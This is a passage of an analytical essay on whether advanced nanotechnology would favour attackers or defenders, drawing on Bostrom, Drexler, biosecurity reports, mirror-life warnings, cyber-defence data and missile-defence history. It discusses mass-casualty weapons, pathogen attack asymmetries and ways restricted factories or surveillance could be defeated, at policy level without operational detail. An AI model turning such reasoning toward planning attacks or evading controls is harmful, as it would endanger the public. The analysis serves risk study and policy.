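| Groups able to attack | Attempts per year | Average successes per year | Chance of a success within a year | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 10% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | Almost certain | Almost certain |

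The defence is equally effective in every row. With a million groups, it would have to stop 99.999% of attempts to bring the yearly risk back to 1%. If a single success could end civilisation, even a 1% yearly risk would be intolerable.

The table probably overstates the effect of wide access, because it assumes that newcomers are as dangerous as the first groups. People who go to great trouble to get a rare weapon are more likely to want to use it than people who own a household appliance that could make one. But even if each of the million groups were a hundred times less likely to attack, there would still be ten attempts a year and about a 10% chance each year that one would succeed. Defenders would learn from each attack, though Bostrom expects that one spectacular attack would also give others the idea.

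Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to attack, the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce the risk from type-1 technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. Suppose that it might take anything from one attacker to 10,000 to devastate civilisation, and that each factor of ten in that range is equally likely. The range covers four factors of ten, and halving the number of attackers is a shift of only log<sub>10</sub>2, or about 0.3, of a factor of ten, so it would prevent disaster in about 0.3/4, or 7.5%, of cases. Punishment would not solve the problem either, since by definition people in the residual do not respond to it. Bostrom finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million of the population, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

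### Factories that make only approved designs

Governments could instead let people have nanofactories that are restricted in what they can make. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) sets out such a plan for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The household nanofactory it describes would be about the size of a microwave oven. Each time a user ordered something, the factory would request permission from a central controller, and it would reject any design that lacked the controller's cryptographic signature. Some designs would carry conditions. For instance, only a doctor could order certain medical tools. The factory could copy itself, but the copy would have the same restrictions. It would report any attempt to open it, and it could permanently disable itself if it lost its connection.

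Phoenix and Treder also want to leave room for invention. Designers could freely combine ready-made blocks about 1,000 atoms wide. A block might contain a motor or a computer, but never the machinery for positioning molecules, so no combination of blocks could form a new nanofactory. Software could approve simple products automatically, and people would examine the more powerful ones.

The block rule would be better at preventing illegal factories than illegal weapons. The same design for a small flying robot might be used to deliver medicine or to hurt somebody. Phoenix and Treder think engineers could make the factory's controls virtually unbreakable, but they admit that approving products depends partly on human institutions. Guidelines from the Foresight Institute also treat what people manufacture as the main risk, and suggest that engineers could design special-purpose manufacturing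 systems to be safe. A plant that could physically make only water filters would need no controller, but it would lose most of what makes a nanofactory valuable.

Controls that are "virtually unbreakable" may not be good enough, because one failure could be permanent. Phoenix and Treder acknowledge that anybody who defeated the controls could build unrestricted factories and distribute them. These would multiply quickly, and the controller could not switch them off. The plan works only until somebody defeats the controls or learns to build unrestricted factories independently.

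Phoenix and Treder warn that a second development project would be far easier than the first, and far more dangerous. Like Vandermolen, they want to share restricted factories widely, so that fewer people have a reason to start one. Tighter controls could encourage such projects. *A Time to Prepare*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, warns of a black market that would be "almost impossible to stop", since small nanofactories would be easy to smuggle. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. A similar rule for nanofactories would leave far fewer machines to steal, but it would also give up cheap local production, which would increase demand for illegal machines.

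Whoever ran the central controller could see what everybody made, cut off a region or a political opponent, and perhaps make what they denied to others. The permanent connection is another weakness, because if factories disable themselves whenever they are offline, an enemy could wreck a country's manufacturing by cutting the network. A grace period before shutdown would reduce that danger, but it would also give thieves time to work on a stolen factory.

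An older idea, the broadcast architecture, applies the same principle to very small machines. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that the machines follow instructions sent from outside and hold no blueprints of their own, whereas every living cell carries its own. By 1992 Merkle, who co-wrote the book with Freitas, had moved all the computing into a large ordinary computer, leaving "gutless wonders" that could barely interpret a command to move an arm by one nanometre. Freitas and Merkle think this virtually eliminates the chance of the machines replicating outside a controlled, artificial setting. A thief who took the machines without the instructions would have little of use. But the arrangement protects much better against accidents than against betrayal, because an insider could defeat it by leaking the instructions.

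### Watching everybody

If unrestricted factories did spread, defenders would have to find people preparing to misuse them. Bostrom thinks this could require "extremely effective preventive policing", and he describes a deliberately Orwellian version called the High-tech Panopticon. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everybody for less than 1% of its output.

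Such a system would have a great advantage over restricted factories, because it would not depend on keeping designs secret. But it would have to cover every country, because a single state that refused to take part could shelter attackers. Bostrom says other states would find this unacceptable if one attack could kill billions. The officials who ran the system would also be well placed to evade it.

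Peterson and colleagues argue that ordinary surveillance might not be enough. The illegal drug trade moves huge amounts of goods and money despite decades of policing, and a secret weapons laboratory could use the same hidden channels. They suggest that a sufficiently worried society might try legalising drugs to shrink those channels. A group with its own nanofactory could be harder to find than a drug gang, since it would need fewer suppliers and no customers.

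The system would also flag innocent people. Suppose that one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is a plotter, and that the software detects 99% of plotters but wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. It would flag about 7,900 plotters and 8 million innocent people, or roughly a thousand innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. The false-alarm rate would have to be ten times lower to reach even that ratio.

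A government could use the same tags to find its critics. Bostrom concedes that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. Harsh surveillance might also create new attackers by giving more people a reason to hate the state.

### Watchers that watch one another

The Foresight Institute describes two traps. In "small kills all", a few people gain the means to destroy everyone. In "civilization suicide", the world creates a central power to prevent this, and the failure of that power then destroys everyone. The institute argues that the more power an office has, the harder people will compete to capture it, and that not all of them will have good intentions. Its multipolar active shield, in which many parties own the parts and watch one another, is meant to avoid both traps.

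Peterson and colleagues compare three kinds of monitoring. The first is ordinary surveillance from above, which they say tends to lead to abuse. The second, which the writer David Brin proposed, also lets citizens watch the authorities. It could limit abuses but would destroy privacy. The Foresight Institute adds that the costs of analysing the information would be unequal. A large organisation could presumably learn much more from it than an individual.

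They prefer the third kind, an automatic network with agreed triggers, like the one the Foresight Institute wants for its shield. The institute borrows Garfinkel's example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts if a bag contains explosives but reveals nothing else about the contents. Some face-recognition systems already work on encrypted images in a similar way and report only whether a suspect appears in them.

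Attackers could try to deceive the sensors, and the institute has no complete answer to this. The network's owners could also abuse it by leaking information. If one watcher used force, the others could detect it and respond, but nobody would notice if it copied somebody's data. The privacy protections make such copying harder to detect, because they are supposed to hide what each watcher has observed. Cryptography might help through a "zero-knowledge proof", which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof might show that a watcher's software had followed the rules, but it could not show that nobody had installed a second, hidden camera.

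The network would also need secure computers. According to Peterson and colleagues, engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. The obstacle is that a multi-trillion-dollar software industry is built on insecure foundations. Peterson and colleagues expect that after a major breach, organisations would probably put even more effort into the methods that had already failed.

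This kind of defence could still work after designs had spread, because it reacts to what people do with their factories. Peterson and colleagues think defending against a nanotechnology attack is much more achievable than preventing anyone from launching one. That may be true of attacks that develop slowly or do limited damage, but if even a few successful attacks would mean the network had failed, the numbers in the table would apply. The Foresight Institute takes some comfort from voluntary controls because, if 99% of people keep to them, the rest of civilisation can help deal with the other 1%. With a million capable groups, that 1% would be 10,000 groups.

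### Structured transparency

Drexler also wants to detect threats without exposing everybody's data. In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), he argues that people usually treat security and privacy as a choice between the two and overlook how much depends on who can learn what. He calls the deliberate design of limits on what each party can learn "structured transparency".

He gives the example of a system for finding domestic plots. AI software inside a secure boundary has access to extensive data. It can follow any clue but report only evidence of particular threats. Human investigators can then ask a limited number of questions about that case. Strong evidence gives access to more information, much as a subpoena does. For the most sensitive steps, several independent bodies each hold a key, and all must agree.

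Limiting the number of questions is a simple but powerful protection. In a country of 100 million people, investigators who could examine only 10,000 people a year would need 10,000 years to examine everybody.

But that limit applies to the investigators, while the software searches everybody's data all the time. A government that controlled the software could change the definition of a threat from bomb-making to organising a strike, and would then receive a list of strike organisers without its investigators breaking the limit. The separate keys would prevent this only if they were needed to change the definition and their holders were really independent. Attackers could also try to make their preparations look like ordinary manufacturing.

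Drexler acknowledges that larger systems would be more complex and harder to keep reliable or to trust. Bostrom also supports exploring the idea, but adds that somebody might subvert the project while building it. Even a system that worked perfectly might lead other governments to build their own without the safeguards.

The approach has worked between hostile states. Drexler points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of missile sites and surveillance flights over military facilities, with limits on their frequency and on what the cameras could record. Each side learned what it needed without revealing its other secrets. But desktop factories would be much harder to find than missile silos. *Defense favoured coordination* suggests that sufficiently secure AI systems could act as trusted intermediaries, letting groups share sensitive information without disclosing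 it more widely. Nanofactory makers might use such a system to compare suspicious orders without showing each other their customers' designs.

Structured transparency could remain useful after unrestricted designs had spread, but only if somebody could act on the findings in time. If a weapon took two hours to make, a committee that needed two days to give its approval would be too slow.

### Building a defence before anyone needs it

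Bostrom argues that a surveillance system would have to exist before the danger appeared, because building one would take many years, while a dangerous discovery might be used within days or hours of being published. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of oppression that someone would only have to switch on.

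The risk that the people in charge would turn the system against the public also adds up over time and across countries. If the chance were 1% each year, it would be about 39% over 50 years, the same as the chance of a successful attack by one of 1,000 groups. If 200 countries each had such a system, it would happen in about two of them in the first year.

Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, because a frightened government would otherwise rush to build a worse project. This is possible, but it assumes that a frightened government would leave the careful project's safeguards in place.

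The case for taking this risk depends heavily on how many groups have access and how much damage each could do. Monitoring everybody would be hard to justify if a thousand groups could launch attacks that society would survive, but much easier if a million groups could each destroy a city. Restricted factories could limit both access and damage, at least for a while. Bostrom also notes that a dangerous technology may at first require special equipment and expertise. While it does, governments could reduce the risk by screening the people who work in a few laboratories instead of monitoring everybody.

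## Comparable technologies: what biology, computing and past weapons show

Nobody has fought with nanoweapons, so most of the doubling times and success rates used in arguments so far are assumptions. Germs, computer code and missiles have real records. Each resembles advanced nanotechnology only in some ways, and their records don't all suggest that the same side would have the advantage.

### Germs

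Biology is the closest comparison for a weapon that copies itself. In *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that biology currently gives attackers a distinct advantage. They identified five broad differences between attackers and defenders and described qualitatively which side each one helps.

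Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), which summarises the report, lists five asymmetries, four of which favour the attacker. A pathogen multiplies once released, but a vaccine has to be discovered, tested, approved, manufactured and distributed. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while stockpiles and response systems cost billions and have to be maintained indefinitely. More than 1,500 known pathogens infect people, and the attacker needs only one. An attacker who fails can try again, but a single failure of defence could be a global catastrophe. The fifth asymmetry favours the defender, who has better access to money, laboratories and open science, though this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

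Nobody knows how much each difference matters, so the count of four against one doesn't show which side has the advantage. The cost comparison probably overstates the attacker's advantage, since countries need most of a public health system anyway for natural diseases. The point about speed is harder to dismiss. If cases of a disease doubled every three days, one case would become more than eight billion after 33 doublings, or 99 days. A real epidemic would slow down as it ran out of people to infect, but the fastest Covid vaccines still took about eleven months.

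An outbreak caused by a weapon that spreads from person to person can be stopped without blocking every infection. Suppose that each infected person infects three others. Air filters and disinfection that blocked 70% of these infections would reduce the number to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out. A thousand initial infections would lead to about 1,000/(1 − 0.9), or 10,000, in total. The defender would not need to know which pathogen was coming. Turner recommends investing in defences of this kind, and nanofactories could make them cheaply. Such defences might also discourage attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a later RAND study treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence.

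### Mirror life

All known life has had billions of years to adapt to other life, so ordinary pathogens may be a poor guide to an artificial replicator. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be a better guide. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things almost always use left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule.

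*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) warned that mirror organisms could be extraordinarily dangerous. The 38 scientists who wrote it worked in nine countries, and some had previously tried to create mirror life. According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, as do the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, and they might not recognise the mirror versions. Most antibiotics would fail for the same reason. Researchers could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but protecting every affected species and the environment would probably be impossible.

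The mismatch would also make it harder for mirror bacteria to feed, because most food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. They would depend on the few nutrients that have no handedness. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* says they might spread anyway because nothing would eat them, and engineers could enable them to digest more nutrients. *Microbial Primer*, a short 2026 review, suggests investigating this safely by testing how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror nutrients.

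Mirror bacteria would avoid two of the obstacles that Freitas identified for replicators. They would copy themselves at ordinary temperatures, which diamond machines might be unable to do. If they grew slowly on scarce food, they would also give off too little heat for infrared satellites to detect. A defender would have to take samples, and *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes an optical test for such samples.

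All of this is still inferred from chemistry, because nobody can make mirror life yet. The WHO thinks the ability to do so is at least a decade away and would take large investments. Two of the scientists who gave the warning, writing for Think Global Health, estimate 10 to 30 years.

The response has been unusually quick for a technology that is still so far off. The 2024 article said that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be so dangerous. The researchers behind it believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium and that two American funders have refused to support such work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes a code of conduct and voluntary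 commitments as a first step towards regulation.

Scientists agree less about where research should stop. Mirror molecules are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but the research that produces them also brings a mirror organism closer. Some scientists would stop short of making a mirror ribosome, which could make mirror proteins. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a Japanese symposium at which speakers discussed the risks of creating mirror life and also the benefits, including new drugs and mirror silk. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisers concluded in March 2026 that the ability to create mirror life was growing.

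This is encouraging for Freitas's proposed moratorium on machines that forage and copy themselves, because in both cases people would give up little by agreeing not to build the dangerous thing. Chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, and a nanofactory could make products without free-living replicators. But the example is weak evidence of whether anyone would agree to give up nanofactories, which would be enormously useful.

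### Computing

Software is the best place to see what happens when attackers and defenders both get better tools. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Cornell researcher Rebecca Slayton disputes the belief, held by many officials, that cyber conflict favours attack. She compares the value of an attack minus its cost with the value of defending against it minus the cost of defence. These costs depend on how complicated each side's goals are and how well its organisations manage complicated technology. In her view, attackers have seemed to have the advantage mainly because their goals were simpler and many defenders were badly managed.

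Her main example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges. She concludes that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. To do physical damage, the attackers had to understand how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges. Computers do not generally hold that sort of knowledge, so the attackers needed expensive and risky spying. But both sides valued the nuclear programme at far more than they spent, so a determined attacker might still consider the attack worth the cost.

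An attacker who tried to disable a country's missiles with tiny machines, as Gubrud feared, would face the same problem. Even if a factory could make the machines by the million, the attacker would still have to know what to break. Killing people at random is a much simpler goal, so Slayton's argument is less reassuring about that kind of attack.

Until recently, most of the evidence about AI in cyber conflict was arguments. Lohn collected nine reasons to think attackers have the advantage and nine to think defenders do, considered how AI might affect each, and found no single answer. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) suggested that AI might help attackers more. Then, in April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave a few large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, while attackers had none. The model was far better than its predecessors at finding flaws in software.

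*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded from access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. Disclosures of the more damaging flaws rose about two and a half times. The average firm's own staff went from finding about four flaws a month to finding 32. Suppliers did not become slower at fixing the flaws that outsiders reported.

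It is less clear that anyone became safer. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell from 1.4% by about two thirds, but the number of exploited flaws did not measurably change. If a firm discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, the share is 1.4%. If it then discloses another 1,000 that nobody exploits, the share falls to 0.7%, but attackers still exploit the same 14. The data rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall. Mosk points out that any benefit might take longer than six months to appear, because attackers had probably prepared most of their current attacks before the model arrived.

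Repair could also fall behind discovery. The firms and their partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, while Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 would take 21 months. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical model of the problem, finding flaws and repairing them are separate bottlenecks, and attackers can get ahead if either is too slow.

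A repair also does nothing until users install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the new technology favours defenders if they can make repairs and get them to users quickly (*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier on Security, 2026).

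Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes 271 flaws that an AI model found in the company's web browser. Mozilla says an elite human researcher could have found every one of them, and concludes that "the defects are finite". Garfinkel and Dafoe assume the same in their model, in which thorough searching eventually favours the defender. Mozilla worked with Anthropic on the project and was pleased with the result, but it also warns that if AI writes code that people can no longer understand, the number of flaws might grow as fast as the ability to find them.

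Defenders are also at a disadvantage because they need reliable tools, while an attacker can use one that fails most of the time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that hospitals and power companies have this need, and that the lack of standard quality checks makes it hard for them to adopt AI. The need for reliability would matter a great deal for an active shield.

### Missile defence

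Defence against nuclear missiles is the standard example of a very good defence that is not good enough. The strategist Bernard Brodie illustrated the problem in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) with the German flying-bomb attacks on London. On their best day, in August 1944, the defenders shot down 97 of 101 bombs. This was a success because each of the four that reached London carried less than a tonne of explosive. Brodie noted that survivors would not have considered the record good if those four had been atomic bombs.

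By the mid-1980s, when the United States was trying to develop a shield against missiles, the Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 warheads that could reach it:

| Share of warheads stopped | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|
| 96%, as on the best day over London | 400 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 10 |
| 99.99% | 1 |

A missile defence would have had to work almost perfectly the first time, against an attack that nobody could rehearse in full. The attacker could also respond by building more missiles, putting several warheads on each one, or adding cheap decoys. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, therefore proposed in 1985 that adding to the defence should cost less than the extra weapons needed to overcome it. The American programme never produced a defence that met this standard.

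The two superpowers had already recognised the problem when they agreed by treaty in 1972 to limit their missile defences. In 1976 the United States shut down its only site within months of finishing it. The Soviet Union kept a small system around Moscow, which led Britain to spend about £1 billion on Chevaline, a project to get its few missiles past the interceptors. An imperfect defence can therefore be a serious obstacle to a small attacker, even if it can't stop a large one.

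How much of this applies to nanotechnology depends on the damage each weapon does. If each factory-made drone that gets through destroys one vehicle, stopping 96% of a swarm would be as valuable as it was in 1944. But if each drone carries something that could kill a city's population, stopping 99.9% may not be enough. Nanofactories would make both interceptors and decoys cheaper.

### Six centuries of war

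The writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that new technology changes the balance much. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, he points out that computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor defenders won. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a million-fold, and biological attacks did not become noticeably more common or harmful. The share of the world's population killed in war each year varied a great deal between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-term trend. Tabarrok says the rate was about the same in 1640, when armies had swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers.

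He tentatively answers that every attacker also has to defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to protect its own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore helps and harms everybody, and the balance of power may hardly change. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different has to provide a lot of evidence. The same would apply to anyone who expects nanotechnology to be different.

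The main problem is that death rates do not measure how easy it is to attack. After 1945, missiles and nuclear warheads made it far easier to destroy a city than to protect one, yet the great powers stopped fighting each other directly, largely out of fear. War deaths can therefore fall while attack becomes easier. A flat death rate over six centuries could hide several large shifts in how easy it was to attack, which governments responded to by arming, making alliances or keeping the peace.

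Military historians do see such shifts. Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, describes a constantly shifting balance between attack and defence. Castles helped defenders for much of the Middle Ages, until states could produce and maintain enough cannon to knock them down. Rifles and trenches helped defenders from the American Civil War until almost the end of the First World War, when new German tactics, and later tanks and aircraft, let attackers advance again. Hammes thinks technology never caused these changes alone, because armies also needed the money, organisation and ideas to use it. This partly supports Tabarrok, since a new weapon might take decades to have its full effect, which gives the other side time to adapt.

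Hammes expects today's sensors and cheap drones to help defenders again, because an attacker has to move and anything that moves is easy to see. He is also more optimistic than Gubrud about defence in orbit, because large numbers of small, replaceable satellites give an attacker too many targets to destroy quickly. But the defender has to modernise too. Azerbaijan attacked with modern drones and beat an Armenian army that had older weapons and ideas.

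Some shifts have been large even in computing, and a reader who replied to Tabarrok gave encryption as an example. A few centuries ago, one hired expert had a decent chance of breaking a code, but now anybody can download encryption software that even a major government is thought unable to break. Online commerce depends on this. The defender's advantage may not be permanent, since in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that AI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

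The historical record is also weak evidence about very rare disasters. If the risk of nuclear war had been 3.6% every year since 1945, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would have been 0.964<sup>81</sup>, or about 5%. The absence of a nuclear war is therefore good evidence only against yearly risks above about 3.6%. The record is even weaker evidence about disasters that would leave no survivors, because any historian would find a record without one, however high the risk was.

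Tabarrok's explanation also works best for states. A small group that does not mind dying has nothing to defend, so it only gains from a weapon that makes attack easier. None of the inventions in his record could double the number of its own factories in days. His argument is still a good reason to distrust a general feeling that powerful technology must help attackers, but it is a much weaker answer to a specific explanation of why nanotechnology would.

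### Which comparisons fit nanotechnology

Four features explain most of the differences between the technologies compared. The last two rows of the table are forecasts based on the designs and calculations described earlier.

| | Does the weapon copy itself? | Can defenders update their defences remotely? | How fast can they make a countermeasure? | Is the set of weaknesses finite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
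| **Pathogens** | Yes | No, each person needs a dose | Months to years | Not in practice, because new variants keep appearing |
| **Mirror bacteria** | Yes | No | Probably years for people, perhaps never for ecosystems | Unknown |
| **Software attacks** | Sometimes | Yes | Often days or weeks | Yes, for a program that doesn't change |
| **Nuclear missiles** | No | Only the software | Years | No, because each new missile is another chance to get through |
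| **Free-living replicators** | Yes | Probably, if the defensive machines are already in place | Hours to months to build, plus time for design and testing | Partly, because all of them need materials and give off heat |
| **Factory-made nanoweapons** | No | Probably | The same | Probably not, because new designs create new weaknesses |

The war record does not fit in the table, because it averages over weapons with many different combinations of these features.

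When attackers and defenders both build more, the balance between them shifts one way for software and the opposite way for missiles. Free-living replicators are closer to software, and weapons that leave the factory complete are closer to missiles. Evidence about one kind of nanotechnology therefore can't settle which side the other favours, even though the same nanofactory might make both.

An imperfect defence can work against disease but fail against missiles. A barrier that stops 70% of infections can end an epidemic, because a pathogen has to get past it again and again to keep spreading. A missile shield that stops 99% of warheads can still leave a hundred cities destroyed, because each warhead has to get through only once. A replicator that spread from one living body to another would face the same obstacle as a pathogen, but one that multiplied in the open air would not.

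Remote updates are the best reason to hope that nanotechnology will turn out better for defenders than biology has. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, and the owner of an active shield might be able to do the same. But an attacker who took over the update channel could disable every defence at once, which nobody can do to the world's immune systems. In 2020, intruders got into thousands of organisations by hiding their code in updates from a trusted supplier, SolarWinds.

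Fast factories would also remove only part of the delay in making countermeasures. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, then spent most of the year on testing and production. Nanofactories could shorten production, but a defensive machine meant to enter every living cell would need more testing than any vaccine, and an attacker could skip the tests.

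## How far laboratory work has come, and what experts estimate

Researchers are working towards nanofactories in two ways. Some use microscopes to place atoms on hard surfaces such as silicon. Others design proteins and DNA that fold into machine parts and assemble themselves in water. Both approaches have advanced a good deal since 2020, but neither has produced anything close to a nanofactory.

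### Placing atoms on hard surfaces

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp needle across a surface, so close that a small electric current crosses the gap. The current depends on the distance, so the microscope can map individual atoms. It can also move them. In 1990 Don Eigler of IBM published an image of the company's name spelled in 35 xenon atoms on nickel, at 4 K, close to absolute zero. Xenon barely sticks to nickel, so moving the atoms didn't require breaking or making strong bonds. In 2003 a Japanese team used mechanical force to pull single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put silicon atoms back. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, counts this among the most important experiments in the field, because atomically precise manufacturing (APM) depends on breaking and making strong bonds mechanically.

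The method closest to practical use removes atoms instead of adding them. A layer of hydrogen makes a silicon surface unreactive. Electrons from a needle can knock off chosen hydrogen atoms, and other atoms then bond only at the bare spots. Lyding (2025) explains in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* that the method was meant to make patterns that survive at room temperature. Researchers have since used it to place phosphorus atoms in silicon and build transistors around a single atom.

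This method is less precise when it runs faster. According to *Model-based Control of the Scanning Tunneling Microscope* (2023), the needle can remove single hydrogen atoms at less than 6 volts, while higher voltages work faster but leave rough-edged lines 4 to 5 nanometres wide. *Constant di/dz Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2024) describes an experiment at 4 volts in which the needle wrote at 10 nanometres a second. Pairs of hydrogen atoms sit about 0.4 nanometres apart along a row, so that speed is roughly 25 pairs, or 50 atoms, a second, compared with a million or more in Drexler's designs.

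### Chemistry with designed tools

The most important recent results come from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that wants to commercialise APM. Its researchers include Freitas and Merkle. The company grew out of the Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*.

The needle of an ordinary scanning tunneling microscope makes a poor chemical tool, because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its tip are arranged, and they can shift whenever it touches something. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses specially designed molecules as the needles instead. The molecules are scattered over a silicon surface, and each stands on three legs, with a rigid cage above them and a pair of carbon atoms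 on top. The workpiece is a silicon chip with a flat tip, which moves over the surface. When the chip passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the needle and produces an image of the chip.

An iodine atom caps each pair of carbon atoms until the researchers remove it with a voltage, leaving a highly reactive end. They line up this end with a chosen atom on the chip and switch the voltage off. Then they bring the two together, going a twentieth of a nanometre deeper on each attempt and taking a new image to see whether anything has changed. They use a fresh molecule to check the result. Barrera and colleagues removed the chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

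The company's next step was to add atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, first cleared two hydrogen atoms from the chip to prepare a site, then pressed a pair of carbon atoms onto it. They built up a small structure in four steps:

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
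| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four carbon atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair too | 27 of 32 | 84% |

The chance of completing all four steps without a mistake is the product of these rates, or about 70%. The team also arranged nine pairs, 18 carbon atoms in all, in an X. The single pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 K.

A 93% success rate is excellent for an experiment but far too low for a factory, because the chance of placing 100 pairs in a row without a mistake would be about 0.1%.

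The same tool was much less predictable on bare silicon. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and that it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then redesigned the tool to pull out silicon atoms. They replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which grips more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 attempts at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The team used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size. In another pattern, they noticed a stray silicon atom and removed it, which is a simple form of error correction.

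A process with a true failure rate of nearly 2% could still produce 163 successes in a row. The three papers also come from one company, which has filed patents on the work and treats the data as its intellectual property, so replication by an independent laboratory would be valuable.

### The trouble with diamond

Most published designs for nanofactories use diamond or similarly stiff materials, and the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build one from them. Diamond has proved much harder to work with than silicon.

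Part of the difficulty is getting the tool to release its carbon, because the chemical bond between them has to break after the carbon has bonded to the surface. Mann, Peng and colleagues (2004), in *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, simulated a tool that held a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms. The carbon bonded readily to the diamond, but pulling the tool away without it took about 5 electronvolts of energy, more than pulling the tool away with the carbon still attached. The tool failed to leave its carbon in four of five simulated attempts, and a version with silicon atoms failed every time. Later simulations of the germanium tool were more encouraging, but two loaded tools would fuse if they touched, so a factory would have to keep them apart.

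Experiments went worse than the simulations. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham and a critic of Drexler's proposals, joined the collaboration to test them. His group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. When the needle was damaged, the researchers had to move it to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. On silicon, a needle is fairly easy to repair, for instance by pressing it gently into the surface. Clean, flat diamond surfaces were also hard to prepare, while silicon needs little more than heating to about 1,200°C. The group switched to silicon and had much more success.

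Published work on building with diamond in this way had almost stopped by about 2013, though the collaboration had once hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030. CBN's first tool revives part of the idea, since it also relies on a weak bond to germanium to release the carbon. But it places the carbon on silicon, and a chain of four carbon atoms is far simpler than a block of diamond.

### Machine parts from proteins and DNA

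The second route starts with molecules that already assemble themselves. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order determines the shape it folds into. In 1981 Drexler proposed that people who could design proteins could use them to build machinery that could position reactive molecules with atomic precision. Design turned out to be the obstacle, because predicting how a new chain would fold was very hard.

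AI has largely removed that obstacle. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and newer systems generate sequences for a desired shape. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that, after 40 years of disappointing progress, this reopens the path he described in 1981.

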